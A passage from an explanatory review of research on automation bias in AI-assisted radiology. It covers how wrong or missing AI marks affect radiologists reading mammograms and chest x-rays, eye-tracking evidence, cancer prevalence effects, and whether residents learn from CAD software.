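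|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the AI's suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the most experienced readers were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still less than half the time. Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in a clinic could lead to unnecessary tests for healthy women.

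The percentages in the table count all wrong categories equally, but only some of them lead to a wrong decision. A reader who chooses category 2 instead of 1 still sends the woman back to routine screening, while one who chooses 4 instead of 2 sends her for a biopsy.

### Why the experiment can't predict the harm in practice

Nobody read the mammograms without AI, so the 60-point gap for inexperienced readers combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. The published rates imply that these readers were correct on about 62% of the 40 mammograms. Even this very unreliable AI helped them on balance if they would have scored 55% without it, but it harmed them a lot if they would have scored 75%.

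Readers' overall accuracy also depends on how many of the AI's suggestions are wrong. Sánchez points out that 12 errors in 40 cases is far more than systems in clinical use make. If only 5% of the suggestions were wrong, and the inexperienced readers responded to correct and wrong suggestions as they did in the study, they would be correct on about 77% of mammograms.

Radiologists might respond differently at work, however. Frequent mistakes can make readers suspicious, so they may follow a rare error more readily than they followed these. Other features of the experiment could have exaggerated the effect. The AI got the first ten cases right, which would happen only about 3% of the time if it were wrong on 30% of cases, so readers had good reason to think it was much more accurate than it was. No patient depended on their answers. Real software also tends to fail on images that people find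 hard, whereas an experimenter can attach a wrong suggestion to an easy one.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that wrong suggestions can sway radiologists at every level of experience, but the size of the drop applies only to the conditions tested.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment that did compare aided with unaided reading. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, some of which the AI had marked falsely. On the scans with false marks, inexperienced readers gave an "unremarkable" rating in 19 of 30 unaided readings but in only 7 of 30 aided ones. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. The false marks clearly changed what the inexperienced readers concluded. With so few readers, the lack of change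 among the very experienced ones may be partly luck.

### Do readers follow a better AI more?

*Effect of human-AI Interaction on detection of malignant lung nodules* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023) tested real AI software. Twenty chest radiologists and ten residents first read 120 chest x-rays, half from patients with lung cancer, without AI. The researchers then split the readers into two groups that had performed equally well, and each group read the same x-rays again with AI. One group used a program trained on a full set of images, and the other used a version trained on a tenth of that set. The readers did not know that there were two programs. One of the researchers worked for the AI company Lunit.

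| Measure | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|
| Readers' AUC, unaided | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Readers' AUC, aided | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Readers changed their first answer to follow the AI | 67% (224 of 334) | 59% (229 of 386) |

According to RSNA's *High Accuracy AI Improves Lung Cancer Detection* (2023), readers with the better program found 63% of the tumours, up from 53% unaided, and their specificity rose from 88% to 94%. The other group had also read the x-rays before but did not improve, so practice is unlikely to explain the gain.

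The same release describes two cases. A radiologist with 16 years of experience missed a tumour nearly 7 centimetres across, then found it when the better program marked it. Another, with 17 years of experience, correctly marked a 3-centimetre tumour, then changed the answer to "normal" because the weaker program had found nothing.

Chang Min Park, who led the study, thinks readers followed the better program more because they trusted it more. This is plausible because readers can check many of an AI's suggestions themselves. If those keep turning out to be right, readers have reason to believe the ones they can't check.

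But readers could have trusted both programs equally and still produced these figures. The 334 and 386 cases are apparently those in which the AI disagreed with the reader's first answer. Suppose readers in both groups accepted 70% of the right suggestions and 50% of the wrong ones, because a real tumour is easier to see once a mark points to it. If 85% of the better program's disagreements were right, readers would follow 67% of them. If only 45% of the weaker program's were right, readers would follow 59%. Those are the reported rates, though the assumptions used to reach them are invented. The eight-point gap is also rather small for an experiment with 15 readers in each group, since some people change their minds more easily than others.

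The programs' own accuracy depended heavily on how difficult the x-ray was:

| Difficulty of the x-ray | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 100% | 95% |
| Intermediate | 85% | 45% |
| High | 39% | 28% |

Even the better program was wrong on most of the hardest x-rays. A reader who has learned to trust it on the others will have trouble catching these errors, because the reader's own judgement is also weakest on those images. Wrong outputs look just like right ones, and someone who rarely sees the AI make an error has little reason to keep checking. People may therefore follow a better AI's mistakes more readily than a worse one's. Lee and colleagues' acceptance rates don't show whether they do, because the rates combine right and wrong suggestions.

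Even if radiologists follow wrong advice more often when it comes from a better AI, that AI can still lead to fewer new mistakes. Suppose one program gives wrong advice on 100 x-rays that a radiologist would have read correctly, and the radiologist follows half of it. That makes 50 new mistakes. If a better program gives wrong advice on only 40 such x-rays and the radiologist follows 70% of it, that makes 28 new mistakes.

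Park concluded that AI helps only when it performs at least as well as the radiologist using it. The experiment doesn't support such a general rule, because a weaker AI could still help if it caught the tumours that radiologists tend to miss.

Morton (2023), in *AI improves lung cancer detection on chest radiographs*, reports that expertise, experience with AI, attitudes to AI and a personality score for perseverance did not significantly affect how well readers performed with AI. Yu and colleagues also found that experience did not predict who gained from AI. Dratsch and colleagues, who looked separately at cases with wrong AI suggestions, found that experience offered some protection against them. A trait that helps only when the AI is wrong may hardly affect an average over all cases.

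### The same advice from a machine or a colleague

Radiologists might defer to any confident source, whether or not it is a machine. To test this, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, showed participants the same advice, all written by human experts, under two different labels. They told some participants that it came from an AI system called CHEST-AI, and others that it came from an experienced radiologist called Dr. S. Johnson. They described both sources as performing on a par with experts.

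The participants were 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Each participant saw eight chest x-rays, each with a short patient history, a suggested diagnosis and findings to support it. Two of the eight suggested diagnoses were wrong but plausible.

Radiologists' accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other doctors' was about 38 points higher. Labelling the advice as coming from AI made no significant difference to accuracy in either group, although radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when they thought it came from AI. Asking radiologists whether they trust AI may therefore be a poor way to measure how much they rely on it.

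The apparent automation bias thus seems to be partly a general tendency to agree with advice. Gaube and colleagues suggest that doctors anchor on a proposed diagnosis and then look for signs that fit it. The gap in doctors' accuracy between right and wrong advice was particularly large for two x-rays that tested known blind spots, behind the heart and at the top of the lungs.

Even so, AI could cause more of this kind of error than colleagues do. Doctors usually look at a case themselves before asking a colleague, and they can discuss the answer. AI output may appear on every image before the doctor has formed an opinion.

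The survey format may also have encouraged agreement. Participants saw the diagnosis first, then said whether they agreed, and had to think of an alternative only if they disagreed. On the other hand, the researchers counted any rejection of a wrong diagnosis as correct, even if the doctor's alternative was also wrong. As in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, nobody read the images without advice.

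About 28% of the radiologists accepted both wrong diagnoses, and about 28% rejected both. If every radiologist had tossed a coin for each wrong diagnosis, each figure would have been 25%. The data are therefore weak evidence for Gaube and colleagues' conclusion that some doctors are consistently susceptible to bad advice. None of the traits the researchers measured predicted which radiologists were susceptible.

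### Cancers that CAD did not mark

An AI can also mislead a reader by failing to mark a tumour. Researchers in London studied this with older CAD software, after a British trial in which 50 readers assessed 180 mammograms with and without the software. The trial found no significant effect on average sensitivity or specificity.

*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) examined what readers did when the software missed a cancer. The study used 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer. CAD had marked the right place in 10 of the cancers, only the wrong place in 11, and nothing in 9. Twenty readers assessed the cases with CAD. Their sensitivity was surprisingly low, so the researchers asked 19 other readers to assess the same cases without it.

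| Type of case | Correct decisions with CAD | Correct decisions without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, marked | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, no marks | 94% | 88% |

Experienced readers later judged six of the cancers probably invisible. With those six excluded, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with CAD and 54% without it, so invisible tumours do not explain the difference.

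Differences between the groups might explain some of the gap, because the researchers did not assign readers at random. The CAD group also seems to have recalled fewer patients of every kind, including those with correctly marked cancers, so its readers may have been less willing to recall anyone. But the gap was much larger for unmarked cancers (25 points) than for correctly marked ones (9 points), which suggests that the missing marks also mattered.

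CAD marked so many harmless spots that an image without marks could seem reassuring. The CAD group had also taken part in the original trial, where each set of 60 cases included only one or two unmarked cancers. Nobody warned them that the new set had nine, and some seem not to have noticed. Of the ten who answered a questionnaire afterwards, four thought CAD had missed the usual proportion of cancers, and five found its marks more useful than before.

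Alberdi and colleagues suggest that when CAD fails to mark a cancer, readers may search the image less thoroughly, or may notice something ambiguous but dismiss it because it is unmarked. Readers were instructed to look at the films before the CAD output, so using CAD as a second reader may not prevent the problem. The problem also occurs with modern AI. In one experiment, readers' median sensitivity for cancers that the AI had missed fell from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

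### Did CAD hinder the best readers?

*How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed the original trial's data because the average could have hidden opposite effects on different readers. It ranked readers by how well they separated cancers from normal cases unaided (sensitivity plus specificity, minus 1), and ranked cancers by how many unaided readers had missed them.

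With CAD, the 44 weaker readers' sensitivity for the 45 easier cancers rose by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). The six best readers' sensitivity for the 15 hardest cancers fell by 14.5 percentage points with CAD (3.4 to 25.7). CAD correctly marked 82% of the easier cancers but only 27% of the hardest.

The finding about the best readers is shaky. Six readers and 15 cancers make 90 readings, so the loss amounts to about 13 decisions. The researchers chose the dividing lines after seeing the results. They also identified the best readers from the same unaided readings that served as the baseline, so regression to the mean could make those readers seem worse with CAD. Povyakalo and colleagues argue that regression to the mean had little influence. But the best readers showed no significant loss on the wrongly marked cancers alone, where a harmful effect of CAD should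 be clearest.

By contrast, Barnes (2008) reported conference results in which readers who were better without CAD were less likely to change their answers because of incorrect marks. The evidence that CAD can mislead readers by failing to mark a cancer is therefore stronger than the evidence that this mainly harms the best readers.

### How can radiologists rely on AI both too much and too little?

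Five radiology societies warn of both errors in a joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*. The experiments seem to conflict, since readers in Dratsch and colleagues' study followed bad advice, while those in Agarwal and colleagues' study gave the AI's advice too little weight (automation neglect). Some of this conflict arises because the researchers measured different things.

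Dratsch and colleagues reported how often radiologists were correct when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Agarwal and colleagues compared how far radiologists moved their assessments towards the AI's with how far an ideal reader would have moved, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. A radiologist can do badly on both measures.

Suppose an AI's output should multiply the odds of a finding by ten, and a radiologist calls the finding present when its probability is above 50%. The middle column below uses the weights Agarwal and colleagues estimated. The last column gives full weight to both the radiologist's and the AI's opinions and assumes they are independent.

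| Radiologist's own estimate | After seeing the AI, with the estimated weights | After seeing the AI, with full weight |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 60% | 89% |
| 15% | 28% | 64% |

The radiologist who starts at 45% switches from "absent" to "present". If the patient is healthy, this is automation bias, because the unaided answer would have been right. The radiologist who starts at 15% gives the AI the same small weight but sticks with "absent", which is automation neglect if the finding is there. An ideal reader who started at 45% would also have followed the wrong advice, so automation bias in a single case doesn't prove that the radiologist reasoned badly.

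Studies also define automation bias differently. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* gave residents deliberately wrong AI advice in a breast-imaging simulation and counted any answer that matched the advice as automation bias. Some of the residents who gave those answers might have made the same mistake without AI.

Radiologists can also change their answers for different reasons. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports the reasons residents gave for revising their assessments after seeing AI output. When they changed the BI-RADS category, they were about equally likely to say that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, that they trusted it more than their first judgement, or that the reason was something else or unclear. When only their confidence changed, the main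 reason was trust in the AI. An overlooked finding is a good reason to change an answer, but a count of changes does not distinguish it from deference to the AI.

The inexperienced readers probably did rely on the AI more heavily, so measurement probably isn't the whole explanation. The 60-point gap among these readers would be hard to produce with weights as low as those Agarwal and colleagues estimated, unless the readers were undecided about most of the mammograms.

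The form of the advice may be one reason. A radiologist can accept a BI-RADS category or a diagnosis as it stands, but must still decide what to conclude from a probability of 30%. Marks on an image also leave much of the decision to the radiologist, and the arbitrators in the London breast-screening study overruled most of the AI's early warnings.

Trust may have contributed, since Dratsch and colleagues' readers began with ten correct suggestions in a row, while the London arbitrators dealt with many false alarms. But trust can't be the only factor, because Agarwal and colleagues' participants gave the AI little weight even though few of them thought it inaccurate.

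Advice can change a radiologist's answer more easily when the case is difficult. A radiologist may be torn between two neighbouring BI-RADS categories, and even slight influence from the AI is then enough to change the choice. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, most of the findings were absent, and many were probably easy to rule out. The AI could raise a radiologist's estimate of the probability that a finding was present from 2% to 5% without changing any decision.

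These explanations for the heavier reliance are conjectures. None of these experiments showed the same radiologists the same images with the AI's output as a category in one session and as a probability in another, and none compared readers who had seen the AI succeed with readers who had seen it fail. Lee and colleagues did vary the AI's accuracy while keeping the images the same, and the share of suggestions that readers followed changed by only eight percentage points.

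## How does AI change where radiologists look?

A radiologist who misses a cancer that the AI left unmarked may never have looked at it, or may have looked and decided it was harmless. Alberdi and colleagues suggested both explanations for the cancers that readers missed with older CAD software. Researchers can sometimes tell which explanation is right by recording eye movements, but not from the readers' decisions alone.

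### What an eye tracker records

An eye tracker shines infrared light at the reader's eyes and films the reflections, which show where on the screen the reader is looking, as RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) explains. The eyes rest on one spot for roughly a quarter to a third of a second, which is called a fixation, and then jump to another. From these recordings, researchers calculate:

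- dwell time, the total time the eyes spend on an area such as a tumour
- time to first fixation, how long the reader takes to look at the tumour for the first time
- coverage, the share of the image that the reader has looked at closely.

Asking radiologists where they looked is no substitute for tracking their eyes. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes an experiment in which people viewed a scene for three seconds and then tried to click on 12 places they had looked at. They did no better than when they guessed where someone else would have looked.

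Coverage is the hardest measure to interpret. People can notice a tumour slightly away from where they are looking, so researchers have to assume how wide an area each fixation takes in, and the right width depends on the tumour and the image. Wu and Wolfe therefore trust a comparison between two conditions more than any single coverage figure. Low coverage isn't necessarily bad, because learning what to ignore is part of expertise. In Kok and colleagues' study, the radiologists looked at less of each chest x-ray than the students did.

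Kundel, Nodine and colleagues studied lung nodules that readers missed on chest x-rays and sorted them into three types based on the readers' gaze. The cut-offs in the table come from *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*. At a normal viewing distance, 2.8 degrees is about 3 centimetres on the screen.

| Type of miss | What the eyes did | Share of misses |
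|---|---|---|
| Search error | Never came within 2.8 degrees of the nodule | About 30% |
| Recognition error | Stayed within 2.8 degrees for less than 0.6 seconds | About 25% |
| Decision error | Stayed there for longer than 0.6 seconds | About 45% |

Readers had therefore looked at or near about 70% of the nodules they missed. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* points out that the line between recognition and decision errors is rough, because some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others. Radiologists can also look at something without noticing it. In an experiment that Wu and Wolfe recount, 20 of 24 radiologists searching CT scans for lung nodules failed to notice an inserted picture of a gorilla, even though their eyes had rested on it for a third of a second on average.

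### Cancers that the AI did not mark

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 10 NHS screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms without AI, then assessed them again six weeks later with a Lunit program that marked any spot it scored 10 or more out of 100. Their sensitivity for cancers the AI missed fell from 71% to 39%.

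The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was wrong on nearly half of them. It correctly marked 26 of the 40 cancers and missed the other 14. It also put false marks on 14 of the 20 mammograms without cancer.

| Measure | Without AI | With AI | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median sensitivity, cancers the AI missed | 71% | 39% | 0.002 |
| Median specificity, normal mammograms with false marks | 21% | 39% | 0.004 |
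| Fixations per second, cancers the AI missed | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Length of a fixation, normal mammograms with false marks | 0.56 seconds | 0.54 seconds | Below 0.01 |

In whole cases, the typical reader found 10 of the 14 AI-missed cancers unaided and only five or six with AI.

The false marks did not do the same harm. The typical reader correctly cleared three of the 14 falsely marked mammograms without AI, and five or six with it. AuntMinnie describes a normal mammogram on which the AI had put three marks. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked an area as suspicious without AI, but only two did with it. The AI's marks had scores of only 10 to 35, which may have reassured the readers.

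Readers spent a median of 25 seconds on mammograms with no marks and 34 seconds on those with four or more. Marks take time to check, but mammograms with many marks may also be harder to read.

### Can the eye movements explain the missed cancers?

In AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Filippo Pesapane writes that the eye-tracking data "explained the mechanism", because readers looked less often and for less time at the mammograms with cancer. The part about time seems to be a mix-up, since Taib and colleagues' abstract reports the shorter fixations on normal mammograms with false marks.

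That leaves a 6% drop in the rate of fixations, far too small to explain the fall in sensitivity by itself. If every fixation has the same small chance of revealing the cancer, and readers miss 29% of cancers unaided, then with 6% fewer fixations they would miss 0.29^0.94, or about 31%. Sensitivity would fall from 71% to 69%, not to the observed 39%.

The few fixations that readers dropped could still have been the ones that would have landed on the tumour, which would matter more than the change in the average. Testing this requires comparing how often readers looked at the tumour with and without AI, because the overall fixation rate doesn't show where they looked. The published rate of 0.47 is also oddly low. People normally move their eyes several times a second, so it must leave out most fixations.

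*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes Taib and colleagues attributing the missed cancers to "reduced search effort". Taib and colleagues also report that gaze changed only when the AI was wrong. But a reader looking at an unmarked mammogram can't know whether the AI missed a cancer or correctly found nothing, so if missing marks make people search less, they should search less in both cases. The test set had only six normal mammograms that the AI correctly left unmarked, probably too few to detect a difference this small.

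Much of the loss probably came from decisions about whom to recall. Readers missed more of the unmarked cancers and cleared more of the healthy women, as they would if they had become less willing to recall anyone. The AI could have caused that reluctance if readers dismissed something they had noticed because it had no mark or a low score. But every reader used the AI in the second round, so its effect can't be separated from that of anything else that had made them more reluctant by then.

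This pilot study tested one product with ten readers who had little experience of using AI, and it included only 14 cancers that the AI missed. It is good evidence that experienced readers can be misled when AI fails to mark a cancer, but weak evidence about how this happens.

### A narrower search with better accuracy

*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025) found that radiologists using AI could search less of the breast and still read mammograms more accurately. Twelve radiologists with 4 to 32 years of experience read 150 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, both with and without a version of Transpara, the program used in the MASAI trial.

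| Measure | Without AI | With AI | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.97 | Below 0.001 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% | 0.06 |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% | 0.46 |
| Time spent on each examination | 29.4 seconds | 30.8 seconds | 0.33 |
| Breast area covered | 11.1% | 9.5% | 0.004 |
| Time spent looking at the tumour | 4.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds | 0.006 |
| Time to first look at the tumour | 3.4 seconds | 3.8 seconds | 0.13 |

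With AI, the radiologists covered about a seventh less of the breast and spent a second longer on each tumour, but they did not reach the tumours any sooner. The program's display may explain these results. It gave each examination a risk category but showed its marks only when the radiologist clicked a button. Gommers and colleagues suggest in *Mammography Study* (Hall, 2025) that the radiologists first searched in their usual way and turned mainly to the marked areas after clicking.

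The risk category seems to have mattered too. Gommers told RSNA that low scores probably reassured radiologists and helped them move on from clearly normal cases, while high scores prompted a second look. The rates of search, recognition and decision errors did not change significantly, so the study doesn't show which kind of mistake the AI prevented.

The radiologists had no earlier mammograms for comparison, and the AI was very accurate on this set. It did better alone than the radiologists did with its help, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. Because the AI made so few errors, the test provides little evidence about how a narrower search affects radiologists' detection of cancers that the AI misses.

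### How marks can help with some cancers and hide others

The two mammography studies can both be right if AI marks guide radiologists' attention. Radiologists would then look again at a tumour the AI marked, but give an unmarked tumour less attention than they would have without AI. The overall effect would depend on how many cancers the AI marks.

Suppose unaided readers find 80% of the cancers that the AI would mark and 70% of those it would miss. With the AI on, they find 90% of the first group and 40% of the second. The figures in this example are invented, except for the 65% in the last row.

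| Share of cancers the AI marks | Sensitivity unaided | Sensitivity aided |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 79.5% | 87.5% |
| 75% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| 65% | 76.5% | 72.5% |

In Taib and colleagues' eye-tracking study, the AI marked 65% of the cancers, because the researchers deliberately included many that it had missed. In the same team's 2025 comparison with British readers, a Lunit program flagged 89% of cancers at the same threshold. Based on the numbers in this example, an AI that good would help overall, but some women whose cancers it missed would have been better off with an unaided reader.

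The figures would be the same if the marks changed readers' judgement but not their eye movements. There is some separate evidence that CAD can reduce how much of an image people search, even before any marks appear. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes a study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people searched an image before seeing CAD marks. They covered less of the image in that first search than people did when no CAD was coming, perhaps because they expected the software to catch whatever they missed.

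### Boxes on chest x-rays

*Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) tested marks shown while radiologists read chest x-rays. Three radiologists read 180 images with boxes around suspected nodules, then read them again at least two weeks later without the boxes. The researchers simulated the AI and told the readers that it had 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity.

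On the 96 x-rays where a box correctly marked a nodule, the boxes had these average effects:

- The radiologists first looked at the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner.
- They spent 1.3 seconds longer looking at it.
- They took 4.9 seconds longer over the whole x-ray.
- They covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs.

Coverage therefore rose, whereas it fell in Gommers and colleagues' study. Matsumoto and colleagues suggest that marks may affect search differently on chest x-rays and mammograms. The order of the sessions may also explain the difference. The session with boxes always came first, and people may read the same x-rays faster and less thoroughly the second time, with or without help. An appendix to Matsumoto and colleagues' 2025 preprint supports this explanation if its session columns are reversed, as they appear to be. Two of the three radiologists then also covered more of the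 lungs in the first session on normal x-rays that had no box (84% against 75%, and 84% against 73%).

The finding that the radiologists looked at the nodules sooner with the boxes is more convincing, because practice should have made them quicker to find the nodules in the second session, when there were no boxes.

One radiologist relied on the boxes much more than the other two. Of 12 nodules that the simulated AI had left unmarked, this reader found eight in the session without boxes and only two in the session with them. The other two readers did slightly better on these x-rays with the boxes on (eight nodules instead of seven, and seven instead of five). Yet the reader who missed more nodules with the boxes on also searched more widely with them. On the eight of these x-rays with usable eye-tracking data, coverage was 62% with boxes and 41% without. This suggests that the reader saw some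 of the nodules and dismissed them, but eight x-rays are very few, and coverage doesn't show whether the reader's eyes reached the nodule.

### Reports that the AI has already filled in

Software can also guide attention without marking the image. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025), six residents and two medical students each reported three times on the same 35 chest x-rays from intensive care, first in free text, then by filling in a blank template, and finally by correcting a template that an AI had filled in.

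In the table, kappa measures agreement with a panel of six radiologists beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect agreement. The novices were the two students and the two least experienced residents.

| Measure | Free text | Blank template | AI-filled template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel (kappa) | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Time per report | 88 seconds | 37 seconds | 25 seconds |
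| Novices' time looking at the x-ray | 28.4 seconds | 16.5 seconds | 8.8 seconds |
| Other residents' time looking at the x-ray | 8.1 seconds | 6.1 seconds | 6.5 seconds |

With the AI-filled template, the novices looked at the x-ray for less than a third as long as in free-text reporting, yet agreed with the panel more often. That change can't all be attributed to the AI. The blank template alone saved much of the time, and none of the eye-tracking measures differed significantly between the blank and AI-filled templates. Everyone also used the three methods in the same order, so practice may have contributed.

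With either template, readers concentrated on the regions it covered, mainly the middle and bottom of the lungs, and tended to look less at the tops of the lungs and at structures outside the lungs and heart. Tumours at the top of the lung are easy to overlook, and the template had no entry for them. Khoobi and colleagues scored only the findings that the template listed, so we can't tell from the improvement in accuracy whether readers became more likely to miss other findings.

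The AI alone scored 0.81, so the readers' corrections made its reports worse on average. The instructions had described the AI as a work in progress, and six of the eight readers reported low trust in it.

### People miss more cancers when cancers are rare

All of these test sets contained far more disease than a screening programme does, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In a laboratory experiment that Kunar describes, volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

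People seem to miss rare targets more often for two reasons. They give up sooner, and in laboratory eye-tracking studies they made fewer eye movements and more often failed to look at the target. They also want stronger evidence before reporting a target, which is usually sensible because an ambiguous spot is more likely to be harmless when the disease is rare.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, found a similar pattern among radiologists. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 breast radiologists at an American hospital. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. Nine months later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session of about three hours.

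The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. The false alarm rate was higher in the laboratory, at 27% compared with 20% in the clinic, though that difference could be due to chance. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers.

The two settings also differed in ways other than rarity. The laboratory readers knew they were taking part in a study, and radiologists in a clinic may have been more tired or hurried. Evans and colleagues argue that people should try harder when they believe a real patient depends on them, which would make lack of motivation an unlikely explanation. That is reasonable, but workload could still have had an effect.

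The prevalence effect also makes it harder to apply Taib and colleagues' results to screening. Two-thirds of their mammograms showed cancer, so readers had good reason to keep looking. Kunar reports a laboratory study in which wrong CAD cues did more harm when targets were rare. So an unmarked cancer might be even easier to miss in a real clinic than in Taib and colleagues' experiment.

### Would triage keep readers more alert?

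If AI removed many of the normal mammograms, cancers would be more common among those left for radiologists. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe, who co-wrote the study with Evans, worked out how much more common. If 4 of every 1,000 screened women have cancer, the rate is 0.4%. If the AI clears 500 of those 1,000 women and makes no mistakes, the 500 mammograms left for radiologists include all 4 cancers, and the rate doubles to 0.8%.

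Prevalence has doubled, but cancer is still very rare. Evans and colleagues thought that even the increase in their study, from 0.3% to 1%, was unlikely to affect how well radiologists searched. In the laboratory experiment, volunteers missed 16% of targets instead of 30% when prevalence was 10%. To reach that level, the AI would have to clear 960 of every 1,000 women without missing a cancer. Ordinary triage is therefore unlikely to make radiologists much more vigilant by raising the proportion of cancers among the scans they read.

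Readers may be influenced by how common they believe cancer is, as well as by the true rate. Someone who knows that the AI has already removed the easy cases might behave as if cancer were much more common than 0.8%. They could then find more cancers and recall more healthy women. Wolfe raised this as a question for research. Readers might adjust after a few months, once they noticed that nearly all of the remaining women were healthy too.

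AuntMinnie quotes Wolfe as saying that the AI in Gommers and colleagues' study could have cleared half of the normal mammograms and still flagged every cancer. This is also optimistic, because the set had only 75 cancers, and an AI that misses up to about 4% of cancers could plausibly catch all 75. Choosing the threshold after seeing the results also makes the AI look better than it is.

If radiologists read every mammogram with the AI's marks visible, they face an even rarer target on the unmarked ones. Take 10,000 women, 40 of them with cancer, and an AI with 90% sensitivity and 87% specificity:

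| AI output | Women | Women with cancer | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 1,331 | 36 | 2.7%, or 1 in 37 |
| Unmarked | 8,669 | 4 | 0.05%, or 1 in 2,167 |

A radiologist who learns from experience that unmarked mammograms are almost always normal has good reason to spend less time on them. But only the radiologist can catch the four cancers among them. If the AI cleared all the unmarked mammograms alone, radiologists would no longer have to stay alert for one cancer in 2,000 images, but those four women's cancers would go undetected until their next screening or until symptoms appeared.

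## Do radiologists learn from the AI they use?

Radiologists who see an AI mark a tumour they missed might learn to find the next one on their own. If so, part of their improvement should remain when they read without the AI. Few researchers have tested this, and nearly all of their participants were residents or students, who have the most to learn.

### Eight residents and 500 chest x-rays

The most direct test in radiology is a French experiment from 2023. Eight residents looked for five abnormalities on chest x-rays: air around the lung, fluid around the lung, hazy areas where something has filled the air sacs, nodules, and masses in the middle of the chest. The experiment had three stages:

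1. All eight residents read 150 x-rays unaided. The researchers then split them into two groups with similar experience and performance.
2. One group read 200 x-rays with CAD as a second reader. The other group read the same 200 without it.
3. Both groups read another 150 x-rays unaided.

In the first stage, the typical resident had 43% sensitivity, 90% specificity and 81% accuracy. The table shows the other two stages.

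| Measure | Stage 2, CAD group | Stage 2, comparison group | Stage 3, CAD group (now unaided) | Stage 3, comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 53% | 43% | 44% | 46% |
| Specificity | 94% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy | 86% | 81% | 80% | 80% |

With CAD on, its users had higher sensitivity, specificity and accuracy than the other group (p < 0.001 for each). Without it, the two groups did about equally well (p = 0.67, 0.64 and 0.96, respectively). The researchers concluded that CAD alone is not an effective learning tool and should not replace teaching.

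Four of the authors had ties to Gleamer, a Paris company that makes AI for reading medical images. One co-founded it, two consulted for it, and it occasionally paid the fourth to label x-rays. The company would presumably like to show that radiologists also learn from using such software, so these ties are unlikely to explain a null result.

### How much learning could the experiment have missed?

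In the final stage, the CAD group found 309 of 696 abnormalities, about one percentage point lower than the comparison group's 317 of 696. If every reading were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about −6 to +4 points. CAD had raised sensitivity by 10 points while it was on, so even on this narrow interval, its users could have kept up to two-fifths of that gain.

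However, the readings were not independent, because only four residents made all the readings in each group, so one unusually good resident would affect a quarter of the group's results. In the first stage, the residents' sensitivities ranged from 35% to 57%. If they still differed that much at the end, and each resident counts as one data point, the interval widens to roughly −14 to +12 points. This is probably too wide, because the researchers had matched the groups beforehand. Still, the experiment can't exclude a useful gain of several points, or a similar loss.

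The accuracy result looks more certain, with a simple interval of about 2 points either way. But accuracy is a poor measure here because most of the five abnormalities were absent from most x-rays.

The residents also had little opportunity to learn. On the 200 x-rays, each CAD user found about 20 more abnormalities than a typical member of the comparison group and raised about 32 fewer false alarms. There were five types of abnormality, so the extra finds average about four per type. Few people would learn to recognise a faint nodule from four examples, particularly with no teacher to explain them.

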